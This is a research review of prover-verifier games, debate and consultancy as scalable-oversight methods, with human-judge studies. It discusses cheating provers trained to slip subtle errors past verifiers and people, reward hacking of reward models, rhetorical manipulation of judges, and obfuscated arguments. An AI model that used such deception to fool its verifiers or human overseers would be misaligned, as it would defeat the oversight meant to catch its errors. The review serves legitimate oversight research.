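One possible explanation is that the verifier learns to resist the mistakes it has seen, and a prover rewarded only for its score produces a narrow range of them. As the verifier improves, writing correct solutions becomes the easiest way to score well, so this prover produces fewer new mistakes. A prover assigned to cheat has to keep producing them. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the roles, because the rule for ending a round and the mix of training data also differed from the main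 run.

Developers face a similar problem when they train language models on human preferences. They train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. If the language model learns to exploit the reward model's errors, developers can collect new preferences and repeat the process.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of reward model retraining with small models, using a 7-billion-parameter model in place of human judges. The reward models became more robust, but most methods gained little after the third round, and some exploitation remained after the fourth under every option tested. Retraining the reward model therefore seems to reduce exploitation without ending it, at least over a few rounds.

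### One model in two roles

Kirchner and colleagues say the helper may lose accuracy late in each round because it shares weights with the cheat. The two roles differ only in their prompts, so an update that teaches the cheat to make an arithmetic mistake also changes the weights the helper uses for arithmetic.

This kind of interference can occur in other games. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) describes it in a model that plays both attacker and defender, and avoids it by giving each role its own adapter (a small set of added weights).

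The reward could also explain the fall in accuracy. In iterative Goodharting, accuracy collapsed even without a cheating role, because the prover was optimized for the verifier's score. The signed reward also prioritizes that score over correctness, so late in a round the helper may become more convincing but somewhat less accurate.

Kirchner and colleagues trained a cheating prover alone against the verifier, but they report no run that trained a helpful prover alone against the same verifier, which could have separated these causes. Kim and Lee also saw accuracy fall, so the drop is well established, but its cause is still conjecture.

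Sharing weights doesn't always harm the helpful role. Kim and Lee's translator also played both roles with one set of weights, and in the helpful role it learned to keep the solver's answer almost every time. Its task was much easier, though, because the prompt included that answer. The harm may appear only when the helper has to work out the answer itself.

### Three networks that don't settle

Merlin-Arthur classifiers have separate networks or optimisers for the helper and the cheat, but their training can still be unstable. Wäldchen and colleagues trained verifiers to tell the digits 6 and 9 apart, running each setup ten times for 12 rounds. Results varied little between runs when the helper could show many pixels, but considerably more when it could show only a few.

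Wäldchen and colleagues attribute the unstable training with few pixels to the lack of a perfect strategy. With enough pixels, the helper can nearly always send convincing evidence that the cheat can't match, so no player gains much by changing strategy. With only a few, the verifier has to choose between answering more often and being fooled less often, and during training the players moved back and forth along this trade-off. Training was more stable when the verifier's loss put most of its weight on soundness. This fits their explanation, which they didn't test separately.

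Wäldchen and colleagues don't say why the verifier also tended to stop answering with one of the two digits when the helper could show few pixels. Possibly this happened because a verifier that never answers "9" can't be tricked into calling a 6 a 9, which removes half of the cheat's opportunities.

A verifier that grades solutions could learn to reject everything, since that scores well when most of its training examples are wrong. One precaution is to balance the examples, as *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does. It trains a single model that alternates between writing solutions and checking them. For each problem, the model trains on equal numbers of checks with the target "correct" and with the target "incorrect".

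The cheating prover can also fail. Wäldchen and colleagues found that when the cheat was a neural network and the verifier became too good to fool, the cheat's training diverged. If the verifier later developed a weakness, the cheat took a while to recover and exploit it. Meanwhile, the verifier was training against a weak opponent, and its measured soundness would have overstated its true soundness. An optimiser used as the cheat avoids this problem because it starts a new search on every picture.

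Wäldchen and colleagues tried to prevent the divergence by giving each digit its own network, trained to convince the verifier that any picture shows that digit. The network for 6 helps when the picture shows a 6 and cheats when it shows a 9. Even if the verifier can't be fooled, the network can still improve at helping. But this design was much less stable than separate networks for the helper and the cheat.

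They suggest that a network with both jobs may be more sensitive when the verifier shifts between soundness and completeness, but they leave the question open. Combining the jobs can't be the whole explanation, because Chang and colleagues' selectors also did both and, according to Wäldchen and colleagues, trained stably on large text datasets.

Anil and colleagues had only two networks, but their verifier's performance on FindThePlus still fluctuated throughout training. They describe three adjustments that made learning faster and more consistent, though none was essential:

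- **Extra verifier updates.** On the erasure channel, they updated the verifier five times for each prover update. This helps to stop the verifier from learning early on to ignore the prover's messages.
- **Extra prover updates later.** On FindThePlus, they gave the prover more updates once the verifier's accuracy had stayed above 75% for 20 steps in a row, up to 15 updates at a time. This sped up the last stage, from a nearly robust verifier to a fully robust one.
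- **A head start for the prover.** They first trained the prover to solve the task itself, so that its first messages would carry some information about the answer. On FindThePlus, this sped up training considerably, but training the prover to convergence first made the results worse.

The first and third adjustments address the coordination problem between prover and verifier. The evidence for them comes from tuning on two small tasks, so other tasks may need different ratios.

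Unstable training can still produce a good verifier. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that their bound doesn't assume an equilibrium, so a researcher can save the verifier when it performs well and apply the bound to that version. The researcher should then measure completeness and soundness on fresh data, because the test scores used to choose that version may be partly due to luck.

### Cycling and forgetting

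Training can also fail to settle because the players chase each other in circles. Suppose that a verifier judges solutions partly by their length, which has nothing to do with whether they are right. Let *c* describe the cheat's wrong solutions, with positive values for long ones and negative values for short ones. Let *v* describe the verifier's bias, positive if it trusts long solutions and negative if it trusts short ones. The cheat wants *c* × *v* to be high, and the verifier wants it to be low. With a step size of 1, gradient training gives two lines:

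*c* ← *c* + *v*

*v* ← *v* − *c*

The sound outcome is *v* = 0, where the verifier ignores length. Suppose that the cheat starts with long solutions and the verifier has no bias. The players update in turn, so the verifier responds to the cheat's new value:

| Round | *c* (cheat) | *v* (verifier) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
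| 6 | 1 | 0 |

After six rounds, both players behave as they did at the start. The verifier forgets earlier cheats because it responds only to the current one. In round 1 it learned to give long solutions lower scores, but by round 4 it had stopped doing so.

*Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves that players in games of this kind keep circling the solution when they take turns and their steps aren't too large. If both update at the same time, they move away from the solution. In the example, their distance from (0, 0) would grow by about 41% every round.

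Neural networks are more complicated because their weights affect their behaviour only indirectly. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) shows that cycles can also occur in some games where parameters affect behaviour indirectly. Training in such games can also stop at a point that isn't a solution, because small changes to the parameters no longer change a player's behaviour.

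In the table, *c* averages zero over the cycle, so a verifier trained on all the cheat's past solutions would learn that length doesn't predict correctness. Suppose instead that the verifier restarts every round, as in checkability training, and sets *v* to the negative of the average *c* in its data. The cheat then writes solutions of whichever length the verifier scores higher (*c* = 1 or *c* = −1), and writes long ones when the verifier scores both lengths equally.

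- If the verifier trains only on the latest cheat, *v* goes −1, 1, −1, 1 and never settles.
- If it trains on all cheats so far, *v* goes −1, 0, −1/3, 0, −1/5 and approaches zero.

This is a reason to train verifiers on a mixture of past opponents. Kirchner and colleagues give every earlier round an equal share of the verifier's data. Kim and Lee double the weight with each round, so the newest solutions always make up about half of the mixture. Their verifier can adapt to a new trick faster, but it gets less training on old ones.

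The cycles are proved for simple games, but the idea that they explain the instability in prover-verifier experiments is only a conjecture. The fluctuations that Anil and colleagues saw could be cycles or ordinary noise. A direct test would check whether solutions that fooled an earlier version of the verifier also fool a later version that has stopped training on them.

The evidence that mixtures help is also indirect. Kirchner and colleagues chose their mixture by checking whether the verifier became more robust from round to round, which suggests that the choice mattered, but they don't report a run with only the newest solutions. Wolf and colleagues made that comparison for reward models and found that pooling the preferences from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. But pooling also gave the reward model four times as much data by the fourth round. When they fixed the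 amount of data by sampling equally from every round, and continued training the language model from its latest version, the results were the worst of all the combinations they tried.

That poor result may have been due more to the language model than to the data. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting the model from its original weights each round worked reliably, while under the other options it often failed to recover from early exploitation of the reward model. Kirchner and colleagues also restart both the prover and the verifier from their original weights each round.

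## Comparisons between versions of the game

Several research groups have changed the rules of the game to fix a known fault. Some separate solving from explaining or move the contest to single steps. Others change the number of provers or let the verifier question them. Most of these versions outperform the ones their designers compared them with, but few of the comparisons test a single change on its own.

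### Separate models for solving and explaining

Kirchner and colleagues' definition of completeness requires the helpful prover to solve every problem. Kim and Lee find this unnatural, because a model can get some problems wrong and still make its right answers easy to check. They define completeness only over the problems the prover gets right. They also add a condition called faithfulness, which requires a rewritten solution to end with the same answer as the original.

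In this game, a translator rewrites the trained solver's work in one of two roles. In the faithful role, it has to keep the solver's answer. In the cheating role, it also sees the true answer and has to argue for a different one. The verifier trains on texts from both roles.

For each problem and role, the translator writes four versions. Kim and Lee rescale the verifier's four scores so that they average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. With *v*′ for the rescaled score, the reward is:

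- −2 if the version doesn't fit the role;
- −2 if it fits the role but *v*′ is zero or less;
- −*v*′ if it fits the faithful role, *v*′ is above zero and the solver's answer was wrong;
- *v*′ in all other cases.

Suppose that all four versions fit their role:

| *v*′ | Faithful, solver right | Faithful, solver wrong | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.3 | −1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
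| −0.4 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.3 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

When the solver is wrong, a faithful translator has to present a wrong answer. The minus sign stops the reward from favouring the most convincing version of that answer, but the flat penalty pushes in the opposite direction, so the version just above average gets the highest reward. The reward therefore doesn't train the translator to make a wrong solution look wrong.

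The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and translation helps only if the verifier or a reader can then spot those errors. Kim and Lee report the verifier's average scores during training, but not how many wrong translations it accepted.

They prove that a verifier-leading equilibrium of their game is equivalent to faithfulness, completeness and soundness together. The proof again assumes that a perfect verifier is available, and also that a more convincing version always earns more than a less convincing one in the same role. The minus sign in the actual reward violates this second assumption.

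### The comparison with the original game

The solver's accuracy was 57.0% before translation and 56.9% after it, compared with 22.3% for Kim and Lee's reproduction of the original game.

The first comparison provides little evidence about the game, because the translator's prompt contains the solver's answer and an instruction to end with it. A translator that deleted all the reasoning and printed the answer would also have kept the accuracy. The evidence for the design has to come from legibility, which Kim and Lee didn't test on people.

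The 35-point gap with the original game is far too large to be due to chance, but at least four differences could have contributed to it.

The helper in the original game began every round as the untrained model, which solves 9.6% of the problems, and had to learn to solve problems and to persuade at the same time. The solver trained only on right answers, for eight passes through the data. Starting the original game's helper from the trained solver would show how much of the gap comes from the helper's harder start.

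The helper also wrote its solution without reasoning first, whereas the solver in the translated system could produce up to 2,048 tokens of working before the translator began. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this difference could be another main cause of the legibility tax. It would be fairer to compare the translated system with a single prover that reasons privately before writing its proof.

The stall in round 4 may also have lowered the helper's accuracy figure. The cheat never caught up, so the round ran for its full eight passes, and the helper's accuracy tends to fall late in a round. This would have affected the figure if Kim and Lee measured the helper at the end of that round, which they don't specify.

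Kim and Lee rescaled the scores in the reproduction as well, because training was too slow without rescaling. Under the original reward, solutions with nearly equal scores earn nearly equal rewards. After rescaling, a tiny difference in score can earn as much as a large one, so the helper may optimize for noise. This can hardly reduce accuracy in the new game, because the answer is fixed in advance.

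### Contests over single steps

In Chen and colleagues' game between a sneaky generator and a critic, a corrupted step counts only if another model never solves the problem from it but succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step. The strictness of this rule depends on the number of attempts, which the paper doesn't specify. With four attempts, a model that succeeds 30% of the time from a corrupted step would still fail all four 24% of the time.

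Chen and colleagues tested the critic on three collections of human-labelled steps, half of them correct and half wrong. The table shows the average of two percentages, the share of correct steps the critic accepted and the share of wrong steps it caught, so guessing scores 50.

| Grader | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the critic's base model | 62.8 | 52.8 | 48.2 |
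| GPT-4o | 70.1 | 68.5 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.2 | 71.4 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, a trained step grader | 69.7 | 73.6 | 58.5 |
| Critic before the game | 70.8 | 71.0 | 54.9 |
| Critic after round 1 | 76.8 | 72.8 | 58.8 |
| Critic after round 2 | 77.7 | 75.8 | 60.5 |

After two rounds, the critic beat every baseline on all three tests. However, much of its lead over its base model came before the game, when it learned from critiques that DeepSeek's model wrote and Chen and colleagues filtered using human labels.

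Comparing the rounds also shows how much the critic gains when the cheating generator adapts. The data for round 1 came from a generator that had not yet been trained in the game, so the critic's first gain, 6.0 of the 6.9 points on ProcessBench, did not require co-training. Only round 2 used a generator that had learned from the game. That round added 0.9 points on ProcessBench, 3.0 on PRM800K and 1.7 on DeltaBench, though part of this may come from having twice as much data. Training against a fixed cheating generator would probably have achieved a good share of the total gain.

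The averages also hide opposing changes in the critic's performance on DeltaBench, which contains long reasoning from models such as DeepSeek-R1. Over the two rounds, the share of correct steps that the critic accepted (completeness) rose from 45.9% to 68.2%, but the share of errors it caught (soundness) fell from 64.0% to 52.8%. Both measures improved on PRM800K.

Chen and colleagues then let the critic supervise other models as they solved problems. When the critic rejected a step, the solver tried again, up to five times. With Qwen2.5-32B as the solver, accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 78.0% to 83.0%, compared with 82.8% for the best earlier grader. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a harder competition, a majority vote over five supervised attempts reached 23.3%, two problems more than the 16.7% reached when the earlier grader chose the answer.

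### Opponents that are too weak or too strong

Further rounds of training don't always help. When Chen and colleagues matched the improved generator with the improved critic to produce data for round 2, the generator won only 13.2% of the contests, and training on those data lowered the critic's score from 76.8% to 72.0%. Against the original critic, the same generator won 32.5%, and training on those contests gave the final score of 77.7%. Chen and colleagues suspect overfitting in the failed run, arguing that a critic has little to learn from an opponent it nearly always beats.

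The generator also needed a reward for producing real errors, evidently because training only to deceive the critic can make it worse at producing them. Without examples of failed corruptions in its training data, only 12.1% of its altered steps passed the validity test, compared with 21.5% before any game training.

*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite imbalance. One model plays both a polluter and an agent. The polluter rewrites a stretch of a correct solution, about a tenth of its length, to make it misleading. The agent has to continue from there and still reach the right answer. The game uses only problems that the agent solves reliably, so a failure is probably due to the corruption rather than the difficulty of the problem.

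At first, the agent almost never recovers. The reinforcement learning method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones, so the agent learns nothing if every attempt fails. If the agent recovers 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts has only a 7.7% chance of containing a success. A group would need 69 attempts to have an even chance.

Li and colleagues therefore add an imitation step:

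1. They show the model both the clean and the corrupted stretch, and ask it to write a short repair.
2. They train it to write that repair when it sees only the corrupted version.

The repairs come from the model itself because it assigns a higher probability to its own wording than to that of a stronger model, GPT-5. By their analysis, the gain from imitating a text grows with the probability the model already assigns to it. They report that four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters became better at finding and repairing errors, and often more accurate on clean problems. The game has no helpful prover, but the imitation step partly fills that role by showing the learner what a good response looks like.

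### Critics that help or mislead

*Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps both a helper and a cheat but reverses the roles. The learner first solves a maths problem. If its answer is wrong, a helpful critic points out the mistake without correcting it. If its answer is right, a misleading critic invents a mistake. The learner isn't told which critic it faces and has to decide whether to change its solution.

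The learner's reward depends on both answers:

| First answer | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 1 + η |
| right | wrong | η |
| wrong | right | 1 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 |

The bonus η gives the learner a larger reward for being right from the start. Each critic is rewarded when the learner changes its answer in the direction that critic argues for. This design is vulnerable to giveaways in a critic's style, because a learner that recognised the misleading critic would know that its first answer was right.

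Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training, 49.0% after one round and 51.7% after two. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain in the second round to the misleading critic, which had learned to attack more strongly by then. That fits the idea that an adapting cheat matters, but their smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, showed the reverse pattern, rising from 55.4% to 57.6% and then falling to 56.1%. Out of 500 problems, these changes amount to about a dozen at most, too few to support a detailed explanation of each round.

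### Five arrangements of provers

Hammond and Adam-Day made the broadest comparison. They trained verifiers under several protocols that differ in the number of provers, what the provers are rewarded for, and whether the verifier can query them.

| Protocol | Provers | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues' game | one, which always argues for "accept" | one message |
| Merlin-Arthur | one helpful and one cheating, of which the verifier hears one at random | one message |
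| Debate | two, one for "accept" and one for "reject" | several rounds |
| Neural interactive proof | one, which always argues for "accept" | several rounds of questions |
| Multi-prover version | two, which both argue for "accept" and can't confer | several rounds of questions |

In theory, with ideal players, a verifier that can question the prover can check many more kinds of problem than one that receives a single message. It can check still more with two provers that can't confer, because it can compare their answers.

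The first task was graph isomorphism, which means deciding whether two graphs, made of points joined by lines, are the same apart from the labels on the points. The verifier was a small neural network that couldn't solve the task alone, and the prover was a deeper one. Only the neural interactive proof with one prover improved on a baseline in which the prover sent random messages.

This result is mainly due to the task. In one simple method, the verifier names a point in one graph and the prover has to find its counterpart in the other. The verifier can't use this method in Anil and colleagues' game because it asks no questions there. Hammond and Adam-Day say the method is harder to learn with two provers, so the failure of debate here is little evidence against opposed provers in general.

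In the second, more realistic task, the verifier had to decide whether a Python program solved a given programming problem. Hammond and Adam-Day took 4,877 problems with human-written solutions and had GPT-4o-mini add a subtle bug to one of two solutions to each. The median bug changed seven characters. GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini played the verifier. The researchers trained all of them for eight rounds by expert iteration, which means fine-tuning each model on the conversations in which it succeeded.

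Every protocol modestly outperformed a verifier trained alone. The neural interactive proof and its multi-prover version did best, improving accuracy by around 11%. They improved mainly in completeness, meaning that their verifiers rejected fewer correct programs. Some of the benefit doesn't require training, since the untrained verifier was also more accurate when it could question a prover.

To get a measure closer to the worst case, Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each conversation ten times and counted the programs on which the verifier was wrong every time. The multi-prover version had the fewest. But a verifier can do well on this measure by being inconsistent, since one that flipped a coin would be wrong all ten times on only one program in 1,024. Verifiers trained alone tended to give the same answer on every run, while most of the others varied, so part of the difference may reflect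 inconsistency rather than better judgement.

### Whether a second, opposed prover helps

In these first results, debate, which adds a second prover with the opposite aim, did worse than both versions of the neural interactive proof because its verifier rejected too many programs. Hammond and Adam-Day's leading explanation is that the provers have unequal tasks, since the one arguing for rejection only needs to find a single bug, while the other has to show that there are none. In one debate after training, the verifier asked the prover arguing for acceptance whether any cases might still fail. The prover named one, and the verifier rejected the program.

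Expert iteration worsened the verifier's bias toward rejecting programs. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of correct programs and 10% of buggy ones. Given 50 of each, it correctly accepts 10 and correctly rejects 45. Only these 55 correct judgments enter its training data, so 82% of its examples are rejections.

Hammond and Adam-Day corrected the imbalance by replacing the verifier's decision with the true one in 80% of conversations at first and none by the end. This improved every protocol on the worst-case measure, and debate did particularly well. It also made the verifier trained alone much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the interactive protocols changed little. Much of interaction's original advantage therefore came from a training method that worked badly for the baseline. In their conference slides, they conclude that there is "still much progress to be made on training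 algorithms".

These results do not show that a cheating prover is unnecessary. The single prover in a neural interactive proof argues for acceptance whether the program is right or wrong, so it already cheats half the time. The experiment therefore compares one agent that both helps and cheats with two agents that oppose each other. It does not include a comparison with collaborative training, in which Anil and colleagues' verifiers accepted every false claim.

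Hammond and Adam-Day summarise two other studies from 2024 whose results are somewhat more favourable to opposed provers. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, but gave only a limited benefit over a judge working alone. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael found that training the provers made judges more accurate in debate but not in consultancy.

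Theory doesn't settle the matter either. The protocols in *How to Avoid Debate* need only one prover in a setting where earlier work used two debating provers, but their verifier follows fixed rules instead of learning them.

### Points of agreement and their limits

The studies agree most on the need for balanced training examples. Chen and colleagues' critic got worse when it trained on contests it nearly always won, Li and colleagues' agent had too few successes to learn from at first, and Hammond and Adam-Day's debate verifier saw too few acceptances. In each case, performance improved when the researchers changed the supply of training examples but kept the players' basic aims. This suggests that some differences between protocols come from how well the training data suited them.

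There is much less agreement on which design is best, partly because the studies measure different things:

| Study | Models | Main result measured |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Lee | Llama-2-7B, with a Qwen2-1.5B verifier | accuracy of the final answer |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B in both roles | accuracy in judging steps |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | accuracy of the learner's own solutions |
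| Hammond and Adam-Day | GPT-4o, with a GPT-4o-mini verifier | accuracy in judging programs |

Each of these studies uses a different combination of task, model pair and training method, so a gain of 11% in one can't be compared directly with a gain of 7 points in another. The amount of computation also differs between designs within studies. The translated system in Kim and Lee's comparison had an extra model and an extra stage of training, and a verifier that questions two provers reads more text than one that receives a single message. A fair test would give every design the same total amount of computation, including the computation used to answer each question.

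All the models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, and newer verifiers may start from a much higher level. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, the verifier was Claude Haiku 4.5, with no game training. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued for wrong answers to hard science questions and convinced Haiku in 12 of 198 runs. When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, it succeeded in 18, an increase that could be chance. These rates cover two scripted strategies, not a cheating prover trained against the verifier, and they could also be low because the verifier rejects too much. Even so, a new training method would have to improve on an untrained verifier like this, and a comparison between older models can't show whether it would.

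## Studies with human judges

In checkability training, a small language model stands in for human judges. Kirchner and colleagues chose it because it costs less and they could vary its size. A solution that a small model can grade might still confuse a person, so they also asked people to grade the solutions.

### Forty-five seconds per solution

In Kirchner and colleagues' main study, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgments of solutions to problems from the GSM test set. The solutions came from the model before training, the helpful prover at the end of each round, and the model trained only for right answers, after 3,000 and 7,000 steps. From each source, the researchers took at most one right and one wrong solution to each problem, and every contractor saw a balanced mix.

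The contractors had 45 seconds to decide, without a calculator or scratch paper, whether a whole solution was valid. To limit learning and fatigue, the researchers never told them whether they had judged correctly and had each person work for at most four hours. The researchers dropped four people whose results looked like guessing.

The contractors could reliably tell right from wrong solutions when the untrained model had written them. They were slower and less accurate on solutions from the model trained only for right answers, and OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell furthest on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably, where checking matters most.

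The human judges became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. By the last round, these solutions were as legible as the untrained model's, but no more so. Since legibility had risen to reach that level, it must have been lower in the early rounds.

Because the right and wrong solutions in each comparison came from the same source, a contractor couldn't do well by recognising the cheating prover's style. The choice of problems is weaker, because in each round the researchers left out about a third of the problems, those with only right or only wrong solutions. A more accurate model gets more problems entirely right, so the problems that remain are probably harder. This could explain part of the drop for the model trained only for right answers, which was the most accurate. It can't easily explain the gains on the helpful prover's solutions,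 since that prover also became more accurate over the rounds.

The time limit is a substitute for real difficulty. Most adults could check a grade-school solution in a few minutes, so the study measures how easy the solutions are to check. It doesn't test whether people can check work that is beyond them.

### The pilot study

The main study didn't include the cheating prover's solutions. The human results on those come from an earlier pilot, in which 10 contractors had one minute per solution. They judged round 0 first, then round 1 and so on, over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues call this pilot potentially flawed, because practice or fatigue may have changed how well people judged the later rounds. Three results rest on it:

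- Contractors judged most of the cheating prover's solutions correctly, but they did worse in later rounds.
- The helpful prover's solutions had poor legibility when the verifier was as large as the prover.
- Contractors' accuracy didn't change significantly over three rounds of iterative Goodharting, in which the prover's only reward is the verifier's score.

If practice made the contractors better over the month, the cheating prover improved more than the pilot shows. If they got tired, that alone could have caused the decline. Fatigue could also have hidden a gain in legibility from iterative Goodharting, so the null result is weak evidence that this training doesn't help people.

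OpenAI's examples show what a subtler error looks like. In the problem they use, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the cheating prover correctly works out that Shawna is 9 but then writes that 5 × 9 is 36. In round 3, it uses 5 instead of 3 for Aliya's age, which makes Shawna 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic in the round 3 solution is all correct, so a reader who checks only that will miss the mistake.

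### A model skilled at subtle errors

Unlike the verifier, the contractors had never trained on labelled solutions from earlier cheating provers. The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds, but the pilot suggests that people were fooled more often. The training that makes honest solutions clearer also produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes.

People benefit only if the solution they see comes from the helpful role. Because the two roles differ only in their prompts, anyone who can prompt the trained model freely may be able to put it in the cheating role. If the roles had separate weights, a developer could release only the helpful prover.

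Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the cheating prover to train critics, models that point out flaws for a human reader, but they didn't try it. Critics need flawed work to train on, and the cheating prover can supply solutions that are known to be wrong and whose errors are increasingly hard to find. One obstacle is that a wrong final answer doesn't identify which step the critic should criticise. Chen and colleagues' game over single steps avoids this problem because the generator alters one known step.

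### One adviser or two

Kirchner and colleagues compare their setup to consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. A debate adds a second adviser who argues for the opposite answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. The second adviser is meant to expose deception that the judge might otherwise miss.

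Early results were mixed. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues had judges read short debates about the answers to questions on long texts. The judges had limited time, and the debates didn't make them more accurate.

Michael and colleagues got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where judges were more accurate in debate than in consultancy. Guessing would score 50% in either format. The questions were about a story that the judge couldn't read, and the debaters could quote verified passages from it. Michael says in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that they hired half of New York University's debate team. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

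Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Debate helped both human judges and weaker models, and more so when the researchers optimised the debaters to be persuasive. Persuasive skill had the opposite effect in consultancy, where *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate.

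In the two successful studies, the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't, so one well-chosen quotation could settle a question. A judge of a maths solution can already read the whole solution and lacks only the skill or time to check it, so the success of these studies may not carry over to judging maths.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) argues that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse can make consultancy look like a weaker baseline than it is. Open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend, is a fairer comparison for an ordinary chatbot. Assigned answers test soundness better, because they guarantee that the judge faces a cheating consultant half the time.

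### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

Two recent studies asked judges for an answer before and after they heard the arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o, with access to reference sources, played the debaters and the consultant, and the judges could ask questions over three rounds. Each format had 448 sessions.

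Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in all. The debates were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of at most 100 words each. Each person judged only one debate.

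| Study | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both studies, debate made judges more accurate and consultancy didn't. Rahman and colleagues also report results separately for consultants arguing for right and wrong answers, which gives human figures for completeness and soundness. Judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the right answer and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one. The two changes were about the same size, so average accuracy hardly changed.

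Debate's advantage over consultancy, which uses a single adviser, was larger among people with mainstream views than among sceptics. Among people with mainstream views, accuracy rose by 6.9 points in debate and fell by 7.5 points in consultancy. Among sceptics, it rose by 7.0 points in debate and 5.0 points in consultancy.

In Carro and colleagues' study, the debate group started well below the consultancy group and finished 8.8 points above it after the arguments, so its gain was larger than its final lead. The percentages are consistent with about 92 judges in one group and 80 in the other, and with so few people, a lead of that size could be due to chance. The evidence for the gain within the debate group is stronger (p = 0.028).

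Carro and colleagues pooled their judges who had read a debate on the same claim, and found that 61.3% of the final answers were right. Of the 28% of answers given with the most confidence, 75% were right. Letting judges abstain when unsure would therefore reduce errors but not eliminate them. A majority vote within small groups raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, while discussion after the debate did not measurably improve it.

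Carro and colleagues also tested language models as judges, but the results were much less consistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. These models were far more accurate than the people to begin with, so they had less room to improve. Still, a format that helps people may not help a weaker model, or vice versa, so Kirchner and colleagues' finding that legibility carries over from small models to people needs testing for each new task and format.

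### Rhetoric in debates

A judge may prefer the better speech even after an opponent points out a flaw in it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured this with debates about four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In some versions, the researchers rewrote the arguments of either the correct or the incorrect side to exploit a known bias, using extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case.

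Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). All four techniques moved verdicts in that direction, by between 7.1 and 11.1 points, but none of the individual effects was statistically significant.

The average probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six language models' verdicts in the intended direction and none in the other. However, training a debater against a judge would also select for whatever persuades the judge. In research that Carro and colleagues summarise, debaters trained with a weaker language model as judge improved accuracy on maths problems but also learned to exploit the judge.

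### Obfuscated arguments

A judge who is immune to rhetoric can still fail if nobody in the debate can find the flaw in an argument. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes this failure in debates between people about physics problems. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they couldn't simply solve the problems themselves.

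In Barnes and Christiano's recursive debates, a debater supports an answer with a few smaller claims, the debate moves to one of these, and the process repeats until a claim is simple enough to judge. An honest debater who knows which smaller claim is false can steer the debate to it. But Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an "obfuscated argument", in which neither side knows where the false claim is.

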